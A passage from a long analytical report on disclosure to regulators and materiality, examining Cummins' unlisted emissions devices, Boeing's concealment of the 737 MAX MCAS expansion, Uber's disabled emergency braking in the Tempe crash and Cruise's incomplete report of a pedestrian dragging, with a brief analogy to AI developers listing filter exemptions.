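Only the claim about parts required the government to show that Cummins knew, or should have known, what the parts were for. Cummins admitted no wrongdoing in the settlement, and a spokesman told FreightWaves, in *Cummins will pay $1.675B fine for engine emissions violations*, that an internal investigation had found no one who acted in bad faith. Even if that is right, it would not have been a defense to the claims about the missing entries.

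Cummins agreed to pay $1.675 billion in penalties. Of that, $1.642 billion was for Clean Air Act violations, the largest civil penalty in that law's history. The company also had to recall the trucks with defeat devices, but not the other 330,000. EPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the case states that failing to disclose the harmless software "also violated the Clean Air Act".

Cummins could have faced a maximum penalty of about $19 billion for selling those 330,000 trucks without a valid certificate. The actual Clean Air Act penalty averaged about $1,700 per truck across nearly one million trucks. EPA did not publish how the penalty was divided between harmful and harmless devices, so nobody can tell from the settlement how much it charged for failing to list a harmless one.

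### Why EPA did not have to argue materiality

At North Anna, the nuclear regulator had to explain why a reasonable expert would have wanted to know about a fault that turned out to be inactive. With Cummins, the government could point to a device missing from a required list. EPA had decided when it wrote the rule that it needed to know about every device of this kind. That in effect settled the question of materiality, so EPA did not have to argue it again for each piece of software.

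If a similar rule required AI developers to list every exemption from a filter, the developer that switched off a filter for one group of users would have to list that exemption even if it believed those users posed no risk. A regulator would need to prove only that the exemption existed and that the list omitted it.

Under emissions law, a certificate still covers only vehicles that match their application in all material respects. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Amended Complaint* (2016) against Volkswagen treated an unlisted device as a mismatch if it could "reasonably be expected to affect emission controls". The Cummins complaint dropped that condition and treated any unlisted device as a mismatch. Cummins could have replied that a device with no effect on pollution was not a material difference. That argument might have failed even under the 2016 wording, because a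 device can affect how a control operates without making it less effective. Cummins settled, so no court ruled on the argument.

The claim for failing to give EPA information is stronger because the section of the Clean Air Act behind it does not mention materiality. That section requires manufacturers to supply information EPA may reasonably need to check compliance. A manufacturer could still dispute whether a request was reasonable, but that would be a challenge to the whole list and hard to win over a single missing entry.

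### The costs of listing everything

The main burden is paperwork. EPA's *Certification Guidance for Engines Regulated Under* (1999) estimated that the reporting it described took an average of 800 hours per engine, or 20 weeks of full-time work for one person. For heavy-duty engines, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for an application for certification* now requires the manufacturer to give each device's purpose, the location of its sensors, the values that activate it and its calibration. If two devices adjust the same thing, the manufacturer must explain which takes precedence. If a device protects the engine, the manufacturer must also describe the damage that would otherwise occur and show that the device activates only as much as necessary. EPA amended this section in February 2026, and it still contained these requirements in August.

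The Supreme Court worried in *TSC Industries* that too much disclosure would bury shareholders in trivia. That danger is smaller with emissions disclosures because the readers are specialists and manufacturers must justify in detail the devices that weaken a control, so EPA staff can start with those. Staff still depend on the manufacturer to classify each device honestly, but they can see the entries for other devices and question them.

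Manufacturers and EPA can also disagree about what counts as a device, because engine software has many adjustable settings and it is not obvious where one device ends and another begins. The heavy-duty rule instructs manufacturers to count devices separately if they activate or adjust the controls differently, which makes it harder to hide a harmful function inside the description of a harmless one. For cars, once EPA designates a design for investigation as a possible defeat device, the Code of Federal Regulations requires the manufacturer to show, to EPA's satisfaction, that the design does not unnecessarily reduce emission control.

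Finally, a full list may contain trade secrets, since competitors could learn a great deal from a company's calibrations. Section 208 of the Clean Air Act lets a manufacturer ask EPA to keep trade secrets confidential, but this protection does not cover emission data. EPA can therefore read the whole list, while outsiders may see only part of it. An independent researcher who suspects that something is missing may have to measure the exhaust on the road, as the West Virginia team did.

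## Boeing's 737 MAX: an expanded system and pilots as the backstop

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. On both flights, a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

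Unlike engine makers, which had to give EPA a list of every device that could change an emission control, Boeing did not have to give the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) a comparable list of software that could move a plane's flight controls. Boeing told the FAA about MCAS but later made the system more powerful, and only some of the agency's staff learned of the change.

### How MCAS worked and how it grew

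Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The company fitted larger engines to the existing 737 and mounted them further forward and higher to keep them clear of the ground. This changed how the plane handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The problem first appeared in a wind-up turn, a sharp, high-speed test manoeuvre that a normal passenger flight would not include. The nose tended to pitch up and the control column slackened, but FAA rules required a smooth transition.

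The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) corrected this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing on the tail, to push the nose down. It acted without any command from the pilots. Each plane had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, alternating between flights. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS would push down the nose of a plane that was flying normally.

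Boeing had already built a version of the system with more safeguards for an Air Force refuelling tanker, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The tanker's version used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation. Pilots could stop it by pulling back on the control column.

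The original MAX version of MCAS also had tight limits. It acted only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the plane handled poorly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a version that could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees each time it activated, and it could activate repeatedly. Boeing also dropped the g-force condition, because a slow plane does not produce high g-forces.

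In its 2021 *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with the Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that the minimum speed at which MCAS could activate had also fallen, from about Mach 0.6 to Mach 0.2 (60% to 20% of the speed of sound). The system could now activate soon after take-off, when a plane is close to the ground and the crew has little time to recover.

Some of Boeing's engineers had noticed the danger. In December 2015 one of them asked colleagues whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures". In June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS working against him, another engineer wrongly wrote that MCAS would shut down immediately if the sensor was faulty. A colleague thought a pilot countering MCAS might end up with the stabiliser badly out of position, but did not consider this a safety issue. Attendees at a review meeting decided that no redesign was necessary. Boeing later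 told the House committee that the company's experts had expected crews to cope using familiar techniques.

### How MCAS disappeared from the manuals

The FAA had to decide separately whether the MAX's design met airworthiness standards and how much extra training pilots of the older 737 would need. The training decision belonged to the Aircraft Evaluation Group (AEG), which had its own staff and reporting lines. The AEG could choose from five levels of training. A pilot could complete Level B on a tablet in a few hours, but Level D generally required a full-flight simulator.

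Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million for every MAX it delivered if Southwest's pilots could not fly the old and new planes interchangeably. In 2013 Boeing employees noted that if they emphasised that MCAS was new, "there may be greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to speed trim, an existing system that also moved the stabiliser.

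Boeing told the committee that it had not hidden MCAS, and that its employees had repeatedly named it to the FAA and identified it as a new system. The committee's staff accepted that Boeing had disclosed MCAS but complained that the company had played the system down.

In June 2015 Boeing told the AEG that MCAS could activate only in a high-speed wind-up turn, which was true at the time. On March 30, 2016, a few hours after managers approved the more powerful version, the 737's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the flight crew manual. He wrote that MCAS operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The committee could not establish whether he knew about the redesign when he wrote this. The FAA agreed to the request. In August the AEG provisionally chose Level B, on the assumption that Boeing would make no significant changes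 to the plane's systems.

That November the chief technical pilot saw MCAS activate at low speed in a simulator and wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because no one had told them. In the 2021 agreement, Boeing admitted that both men then concealed the change from the AEG. The chief technical pilot asked the AEG twice more to delete MCAS from its training report, again saying it was outside normal operation. In July 2017 the AEG published a report that required only Level B training and did not mention MCAS. The FAA estimated that pilots could complete the approved computer course in about two hours.

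The agreement does not name either pilot. Prosecutors later charged Forkner over these events, and a jury acquitted him, so the account of what he knew and intended is Boeing's admission, not a court's finding.

The 2015 briefing was accurate at the time, but it became misleading once Boeing changed MCAS and let the AEG keep relying on the old description. The requests to delete MCAS made this worse because they repeated a reason that was no longer true.

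### The pilots' four seconds

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake and relied on the pilots to stop it. It assumed that they would treat the problem as a runaway stabiliser, a known emergency in which the electric motor drives the stabiliser towards the end of its range. In its guidance, the FAA presumed that pilots would recognise a runaway and complete the procedure for it within four seconds.

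Boeing's assumption that pilots would react in time helped to justify using one sensor. Under FAA guidance, the failure of a single component should not cause a catastrophe, which normally means deaths and the loss of the plane. Because of this assumption, Boeing gave an unwanted MCAS activation a lower hazard rating, and MCAS did not need a second sensor at that rating.

Suppose a sensor fails in this way once in 100,000 flight hours. If one crew in 100 reacts too slowly to prevent a crash, there will be a crash about once in 10 million hours. The FAA's usual target for catastrophic failures is about one in a billion hours, so even if pilots prevented a crash 99% of the time, the crash rate would still be 100 times the target.

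Little evidence supported the four-second reaction time. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, found no studies that supported the FAA's guidance on reaction times and noted that pilots in real accidents may take much longer. In Boeing's own simulator tests in 2012, one test pilot, working closely with a colleague, reacted in about four seconds. Another took more than 10 seconds and found the result "catastrophic", because by then it was too late to control the plane's speed. An engineer asked whether Boeing should raise the hazard rating, since some pilots might not recognise the problem quickly enough. Boeing repeated the 10-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 but could find no record of giving any of them to the FAA.

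Two test pilots cannot show how often airline crews would be too slow, and these tests used the early design in an extreme turn. But the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, found that Boeing's simulator tests left out some of the other alarms that a faulty sensor could set off, which made the tests too easy in that respect. An FAA expert who saw the 10-second result would have had good reason to ask for more tests, so the result would probably be material under the North Anna standard.

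The Lion Air crew did face those other alarms. One of the plane's sensors was off by 21 degrees, which made the control column shake to warn of a stall and produced false airspeed and altitude readings. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down, activating more than 20 times in about six minutes. Investigators later found in a simulator that after two activations without a correction, the column became too heavy to move.

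MCAS had also activated on the same plane's previous flight, and that crew landed safely. Even so, the safety board found that the pilots on that flight and on the two that crashed did not respond as Boeing had assumed they would.

Boeing sent airlines an explanation of MCAS on November 10, 2018, four months before the Ethiopian Airlines crash. On that flight MCAS activated four times, and the crew could not save the plane. Telling operators about a dangerous system is therefore no substitute for fixing it. Boeing later redesigned MCAS to use both sensors and, Insurance Journal (2020) reported, not to activate repeatedly. In January 2020 it also recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots.

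### The alert that did not work

Another safeguard, the "AOA Disagree" alert, should have warned the Lion Air crew about the sensor. It was supposed to light up if readings from the two angle-of-attack (AOA) sensors differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. The alert was standard on every MAX, but a software error made it work only on planes with an optional AOA display. More than 80% of the fleet did not have that display.

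Boeing documented the problem in August 2017 and postponed the repair until 2020. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing told neither the airlines nor the FAA before the Lion Air crash. In August 2018, it produced a manual for Lion Air that described and illustrated a working alert.

Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the alert was not critical to safety, which would support arguing that the omission was immaterial. But the sensors differed by 21 degrees, more than enough to trigger a working alert, and Indonesian investigators concluded that the lack of one had made it harder for the crew to understand what was happening. A pilot who trusts the manual will take the absence of an alert as evidence that the sensors agree.

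The FAA's acting administrator also told the committee that Boeing had to install a working alert on every MAX because the alert was part of the approved design. On that view, Boeing had broken a rule even if the alert did not affect safety, as with the unlisted devices in Cummins engines.

### The prosecutions and the SEC order

In January 2021 the Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the AEG. The department agreed to defer prosecution for three years and drop the charge if Boeing kept to the agreement. Boeing agreed to pay $2.51 billion, made up of $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for the victims' families and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. The penalty equaled the amount Boeing estimated it had saved by avoiding simulator training.

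A grand jury indicted Forkner in October 2021. Judge Reed O'Connor threw out two counts of fraud involving aircraft parts, ruling that MCAS was not a "part" under the statute, which left four counts of wire fraud. Forkner's lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the expansion, that his chat messages were about a malfunctioning simulator, and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 the jury acquitted him after deliberating for less than two hours. Juries do not give reasons, so it is unclear whether the jurors doubted his knowledge, his intent or the importance of what he left out.

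The SEC's case, settled in September 2022, was about what Boeing had told investors. A month after the Lion Air crash, Boeing issued a press release that highlighted possible errors by pilots and maintenance staff and assured readers that the MAX was safe. It did not mention that an internal review had found MCAS to be an ongoing safety issue, or that Boeing was already redesigning it. After the second crash, the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said publicly that nothing had slipped through certification although, according to the SEC, he knew of evidence to the contrary. Boeing paid $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC relied on provisions that require only negligence, so it did not have to prove intent to defraud, which prosecutors had failed to prove against Forkner.

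In May 2024 the Department of Justice told the court in the criminal case against Boeing that the company had breached the 2021 agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent fraud. Boeing agreed in July to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December.

Boeing and the Department of Justice then signed the *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025). Boeing admitted that the facts amounted to a crime and agreed to pay another $243.6 million in penalties and $444.5 million to the families. It also agreed to spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety. Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing could choose its own compliance consultant and would not have an independent monitor.

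O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025 because he believed he had no authority to refuse, though he said the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (Insurance Journal, 2026). The Fifth Circuit rejected the families' appeal in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), holding that it had no jurisdiction to review the merits of the dismissal. In May the court refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

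So no jury decided whether Boeing's omissions were material. The closest a court came was in a dispute over the families' rights, when O'Connor treated the people who died as "crime victims". Under the statute, that means the offence directly and proximately harmed them. This is a stronger finding than materiality, because a fact can be material even if concealing it harms no one.

### Did the FAA already know?

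Boeing's best answer to the criminal charge was that it had told other people at the FAA. The Department of Justice accepted that Boeing employees had disclosed the expansion to staff responsible for airworthiness. But not all of those staff knew. According to Courthouse News, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found in a 2020 timeline of the certification that flight-test staff had known of the change, while certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training said they had not. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reported that Boeing had also failed to submit certification documents on the modifications.

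| Fact | Flight-test staff | Certification engineers | Training staff (AEG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCAS existed | Knew | Had fragmentary information | Knew |
| Boeing had expanded MCAS | Knew | Said they did not know | Learned after the Lion Air crash |
| A test pilot took more than 10 seconds to react | No record that Boeing told them | No record that Boeing told them | No record that Boeing told them |
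| The AOA Disagree alert did not work on most planes | Not told before the Lion Air crash | Not told before the Lion Air crash | Not told before the Lion Air crash |

Boeing's answer is strongest on the system's expansion. An employee who knew FAA pilots had flown the new version might honestly have believed the whole agency was aware of it, which would make intent harder to prove. In 2021, the Justice Department also cited the disclosures as one reason not to appoint an independent monitor for Boeing.

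They did not defeat the charge, because the AEG was making its own decision and still relied on the old description. Under *Escobar*, a government's actual knowledge can be strong evidence that an omission was immaterial, but that inference holds only if the people who know make the decision or tell those who do. A flight-test pilot assesses how the plane handles and may have no reason to check what another office has written about training. Boeing admitted that its technical pilots understood they were responsible for updating the AEG. It also had reason to expect the AEG to care. In November 2016 the chief technical pilot warned colleagues that telling regulators about a different change to the flight controls "would be a huge threat" to the Level B decision.

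The FAA was partly to blame for the gap between its offices. According to HSToday, the inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that limitations in the FAA's guidance had led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. The committee's senior Republicans made a similar point in a statement published by AJOT. A company that did not know how an agency divided its work could fairly use this as a defence, but Boeing did know, because it had a separate team for dealing with the AEG. It could easily have avoided the problem by notifying every office that had received the original description of the change.

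Knowledge was just as divided among employees at Boeing. The MAX's chief project engineer approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to react. At North Anna, the licensing board held the power company responsible for whatever its employees knew. If a regulator applied that rule to Boeing, the engineer's ignorance would not excuse the company.

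### Safety-critical information after 2020

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers of large airliners to give the FAA "safety critical information", even where the FAA has delegated certification work to the manufacturer's own employees. This includes:

- the design, intended functions and failure modes of any system that, without a command from the crew, operates a function needed to control the plane or changes its flight path or airspeed;
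- similar details of the autopilot and automatic throttle;
- any failure or operating condition that the manufacturer expects, or has concluded, would have a hazardous or catastrophic outcome;
- any handling problem that would break the rules without software to correct it;
- a safety assessment of these automatic systems, and of any other component whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

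MCAS moved the stabiliser without a command from the pilot and corrected a handling problem, so the Act would have required Boeing to describe it in detail whether or not Boeing called the system new. The 10-second result would probably count too, because Boeing had concluded that an unwanted activation was catastrophic if the pilot reacted slowly. The broken alert is a harder case because it just displayed a warning, and the Act would cover it only if its failure could itself have a hazardous outcome.

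Under the Act, the manufacturer must report new information, or a change in design or analysis, if it would "materially alter" what it has already submitted. Boeing would have struggled to argue that the increase from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees fell short of that standard. The Act also ordered the FAA to require safety assessments that use realistic pilot response times.

A manufacturer that knowingly breaks the disclosure rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, the same amount Boeing had promised Southwest for a single plane. Because the penalty covers only knowing violations, a company could still avoid it if its employees each knew only part of the facts.

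The Act requires companies to send the information to the head of the FAA, but it may still not reach every office that needs it. The FAA must also make sure flight manuals describe any system that acts without a pilot's command and explain what the crew should do if the system fails. Under that rule, MCAS would have had to appear in the manuals even if the AEG still believed it activated only in high-speed turns.

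## Self-driving cars: Uber's disabled braking and Cruise's incomplete report

Companies testing self-driving cars in Arizona had no disclosure duty like the one Congress gave aircraft makers in 2020. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Uber had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off during tests, and no rule required the company to tell anyone.

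In October 2023 a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. By then a federal order required companies to report such crashes. Cruise filed a report but left out the dragging.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

The Uber car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's own sensors and driving software. An operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious road crashes as well as air accidents, studied the car's data and video. This timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

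| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Operator | Volvo's system, had it been on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone | |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle | | |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | Reclassifies her repeatedly as an unknown object, a vehicle or a bicycle | | |
| 2.5 | Predicts that the "bicycle" will stay in the next lane | | Warns the driver |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | | |
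| 1.4 | | | Starts to brake |
| 1.2 | Identifies an emergency and holds off braking for one second | | |
| 1 | | Looks up | |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | | |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer | |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road.

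The last column comes from simulations Volvo ran after the crash. Volvo tried 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and direction, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly and that the driver did nothing. In 17, the car missed her because it slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

Volvo had an interest in a good result, and Uber's car was travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the top speed for the system's pedestrian function. But tests by Thatcham Research, a British testing centre, supported Volvo's conclusion. Thatcham drove the same model at the same speed towards a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

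### Why Uber weakened the braking

Volvo's system worked normally when a person drove the car and switched off whenever Uber's software took over. Volvo had made this possible. Both companies said the two systems were incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other. The brakes also had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

The problem was real, but Uber solved it within nine months of the crash. By December 2018 it had moved its radars to a different frequency and worked out with Volvo which system's commands should take priority.

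Uber had also restricted its own software's braking. If avoiding a collision would take very hard braking, above 7 metres per second squared, the software waited one second before doing anything. This gave it time to check that the hazard was real and gave the operator time to take over, although no alert sounded during that second. After the delay, the car braked hard only if it could still avoid the collision within Uber's limits. If it could not, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

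Uber disabled the braking because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. That concern had some basis. Between September 2016 and the crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB did not say how many of those followed sudden braking.

Besides the delay, Uber limited how quickly the braking could build up. The software identified the emergency when the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and travelling at 43 mph. By a rough calculation, braking immediately at 7 metres per second squared would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph, but only to about 35 mph with the limit on build-up in place. After the crash Uber removed the delay, let the car brake hard to soften an impact, and allowed the braking to build up four times as fast.

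Finally, Uber had cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one. Until autumn 2017, one operator watched the road while another sat in the passenger seat and noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then fitted a tablet that made these notes easier to enter, and gave both jobs to the driver. It told investigators that using one operator per car let it run more test cars.

Uber had a plausible reason for each decision, but the NTSB criticized the company for removing several layers of protection without replacing them, leaving the operator to prevent any crash the software could not handle.

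### The operator as a backstop

According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react to Herzberg and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break.

Vasquez was breaking Uber's rules, but her inattention was predictable. People get worse at monitoring a machine as it becomes more reliable. Researchers call this automation complacency and have found it among air traffic controllers, pilots and ships' crews. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Boeing had relied on pilots to react within four seconds, but those pilots were flying the plane, whereas Vasquez's main job was to watch.

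Uber also had direct evidence that its operators did not always watch the road. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it reviewed video from inside its cars and caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. It retrained nine and fired nine. Uber admitted that it seldom checked the video unless someone had reported a problem, so the true number may well have been higher. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's video.

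If an emergency is equally likely at any moment, an operator who looks away 34% of the time will be looking away at the start of about one emergency in three. If a second operator looks away just as often, but independently, both will be looking away at the start of only about 12% of emergencies. In practice the benefit would be smaller because the second operator also had a laptop to look at, though that person might also have discouraged the first from watching television.

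A safety report that said "a trained operator monitors the vehicle at all times" would therefore have been a half-truth at best. Uber trained its operators for three weeks and told them to monitor the road, but a regulator would also have needed to know that Uber had cut the crew to one, rarely checked the cameras, and had already caught 18 people using their phones.

### Why Uber had little to misstate

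Uber made no such statement to Arizona because Arizona did not ask for one. When Uber started testing there, a 2015 executive order allowed automated cars on public roads as long as someone, inside or outside the car, could direct its movement if necessary. Companies did not have to apply for permission or describe their safeguards.

The governor issued a second order 17 days before the crash. It required companies testing cars with nobody inside to state in writing that the cars met federal standards and could stop safely on their own if the system failed. The state had no process for checking these statements. Uber always had an operator in the car, so it did not have to submit one.

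The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal safety standards for vehicles, did not require automatic emergency braking, so Uber broke no federal standard by switching it off. NHTSA invited developers to submit safety self-assessments, but it did not require them or evaluate the ones it received. Uber first published one in November 2018, eight months after the crash.

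Arizona had not given any official the job of deciding whether Uber could test at 45 mph at night. The missing facts would almost certainly have mattered to a competent official making that decision. But Uber's silence was a pure omission, and the *Kungys* test did not apply because there was neither a statement nor a decision for it to influence.

Pennsylvania took a different approach. In July 2018 it published guidance, heavily influenced by the Tempe crash, that asked developers how they would deal with operator fatigue and inattention. To test above 25 mph, a developer had to put a second operator in the car or give a single operator extra training. Applying for a permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state did so. None was approved on its first application, because officials asked every company for more documents or a clearer explanation.

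A general duty to submit a safety plan might not have revealed that Volvo's braking was off, because a developer could describe its operators and its own software at length without mentioning a system it no longer used. An itemised form, like the one in emissions law, could include questions about which factory-fitted safety systems the developer had disabled and what had replaced them.

### Consequences and recommendations

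The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The Board does not assign legal liability, and federal law bars using its reports as evidence in civil damages claims.

Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, and Uber closed its Tempe operation that May. In March 2019 an Arizona county prosecutor announced that there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez, whom Uber had relied on to catch its software's mistakes, for negligent homicide in 2020. She was the only person convicted, pleading guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and receiving three years of supervised probation.

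Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It put two people in each car and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds.

The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require developers to submit safety self-assessments, and that it evaluate whether their safeguards were adequate, including how they kept operators attentive. Submission was voluntary, and by November 2019 only 16 companies had submitted an assessment, although California alone had issued 62 testing permits. The assessments varied greatly in detail. The NTSB also urged Arizona to require an application with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and to have experts review the application before testing began. Arizona had not changed its rules when the NTSB published its report.

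NHTSA (2020) replied to the Board in March 2020 but did not make the reports compulsory. Instead, in 2021 it issued a Standing General Order requiring named companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. Cruise was subject to this order in October 2023.

### What Cruise knew and what it reported

On the evening of October 2 in San Francisco, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the lights, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and drove off. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet, causing serious injuries.

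Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what it had told regulators. The firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents for a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission.

The report shows that Cruise learned about the dragging within hours. At 3:45 a.m. its director of systems integrity, Matthew Wood, posted in a company chat channel that the car had stopped and then driven on. A colleague asked whether the pedestrian had been under the car as it moved, and Wood said he believed so. More than 100 employees knew before Cruise briefed its regulators that day.

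Before the briefing, NHTSA asked how the car had moved after the impact, and whether the software or Cruise's remote staff could tell that someone was trapped underneath. At a preparatory meeting, Cruise's deputy general counsel called the car's movement the "biggest issue".

The Cruise team planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging and then take questions. Wood's internet connection kept failing, and NHTSA's staff did not see the whole video. Nobody from Cruise told them what they had missed. Michigan Public (2024) quoted the law firm's finding that employees "remained silent" instead of making sure that regulators understood. One of Cruise's lawyers told a colleague afterwards that the video had cut out before the car started moving again, and that he expected NHTSA to have questions once it received the full version.

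Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m. About an hour later it filed the written report that the Standing General Order required within a day of a crash. The form called for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but Cruise's account ended with the first impact.

The paralegal who drafted the report said he did not know about the dragging. Company policy required approval from the deputy general counsel who had discussed the issue that morning. While editing the report, Cruise changed its wording from "launching" the pedestrian in front of its car to "deflecting" her, but nobody discussed adding that the car had dragged her.

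On October 6, Forbes reported a local politician's statement that the car had dragged the woman. Four days later, Cruise told NHTSA in a follow-up report that there were no updates. The same paralegal had asked colleagues whether there was any news about the incident or the woman's condition. One replied "unfortunately no", referring only to her condition, but the paralegal took this as the answer to both questions. Cruise finally reported the dragging in its 30-day report on November 3, after GM had urged it to.

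The paralegal's ignorance helps explain the omission, but it would not excuse the company under the North Anna licensing board's approach, because so many other employees knew.

### The video defence

Cruise's main defence was that it had shown regulators the video, or tried to, and had assumed that it would "speak for itself". Its senior director of federal affairs argued that NHTSA could have asked questions in the meeting or after receiving the full recording. Some employees also believed that the form covered only the collision, not what the car did next. That reading is hard to reconcile with the words "post-crash details", and the employee who had set up Cruise's reporting system disagreed with it.

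There is good evidence that people who saw the video properly could learn of the dragging from it. It played without trouble at a meeting with San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials on the afternoon of October 3, and they discussed the dragging with Cruise. NHTSA's staff also noticed the dragging once they had the full recording. Cruise would hardly have sent the regulator a video of the dragging if it had been determined to hide it.

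But a regulator could easily have missed the dragging in the video, which showed nine camera views at once with no sound. The dragging appeared in only one view. Even Cruise's vice president of global government affairs said she did not realise the car had dragged the woman when she watched the video while briefing the San Francisco mayor's office. She noticed only that the car had moved again.

The video did not correct the written report either. An official who read only the report would have thought that the car hit the woman and stopped. In *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the U.S. Attorney's Office acknowledged that Cruise sent the video the same day, but still considered the report inaccurate and incomplete because NHTSA's form had specifically asked for the missing information. This fits the reasoning in *Thompson*, since Cruise had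 given a selective answer to a direct question.

The defence also fails on materiality under *Escobar*, because NHTSA changed its response once it knew about the dragging. On October 13 an agency official told Cruise that the car's failure to stay stopped had "a lot of us concerned", and three days later NHTSA opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians.

### Findings and penalties

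Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise's leaders or employees intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgment, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude, and called relying on the video "fundamentally flawed". Cruise accepted these conclusions in a blog post.

The firm's clients were Cruise and GM, and it did not interview any regulators. The legal scholar Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's report documented Cruise's internal discussions at length but contained nothing about GM's. The firm also could not settle a dispute with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which said that Cruise had shown it only part of the video at a meeting on October 3. All but one of the Cruise employees at the meeting remembered playing the full video, and a forensic search of Wood's computer was inconclusive.

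The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023. In December the utilities commission ordered Cruise to explain why it should not be penalised for giving incomplete information. According to Fortune (2024), the fine could have reached $1.5 million, and Cruise offered $75,000. The commission fined it $112,500. NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million in September 2024 over its incomplete reports (*Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report after last year's pedestrian*, 2024).

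In November 2024 Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The Justice Department deferred prosecution for three years, and Cruise agreed to pay $500,000, set up a safety compliance programme and report on it annually. The admission is hard to reconcile with the law firm's more favourable finding on intent. However, Cruise had described that finding as covering the oral briefings, and the charge was about the written report.

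The three fines came to about $2.1 million, but losing the permits hurt Cruise far more. It paused driving nationwide, recalled its software and laid off about a quarter of its staff. Its chief executive left, as did key leaders in its legal, government affairs and safety teams. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

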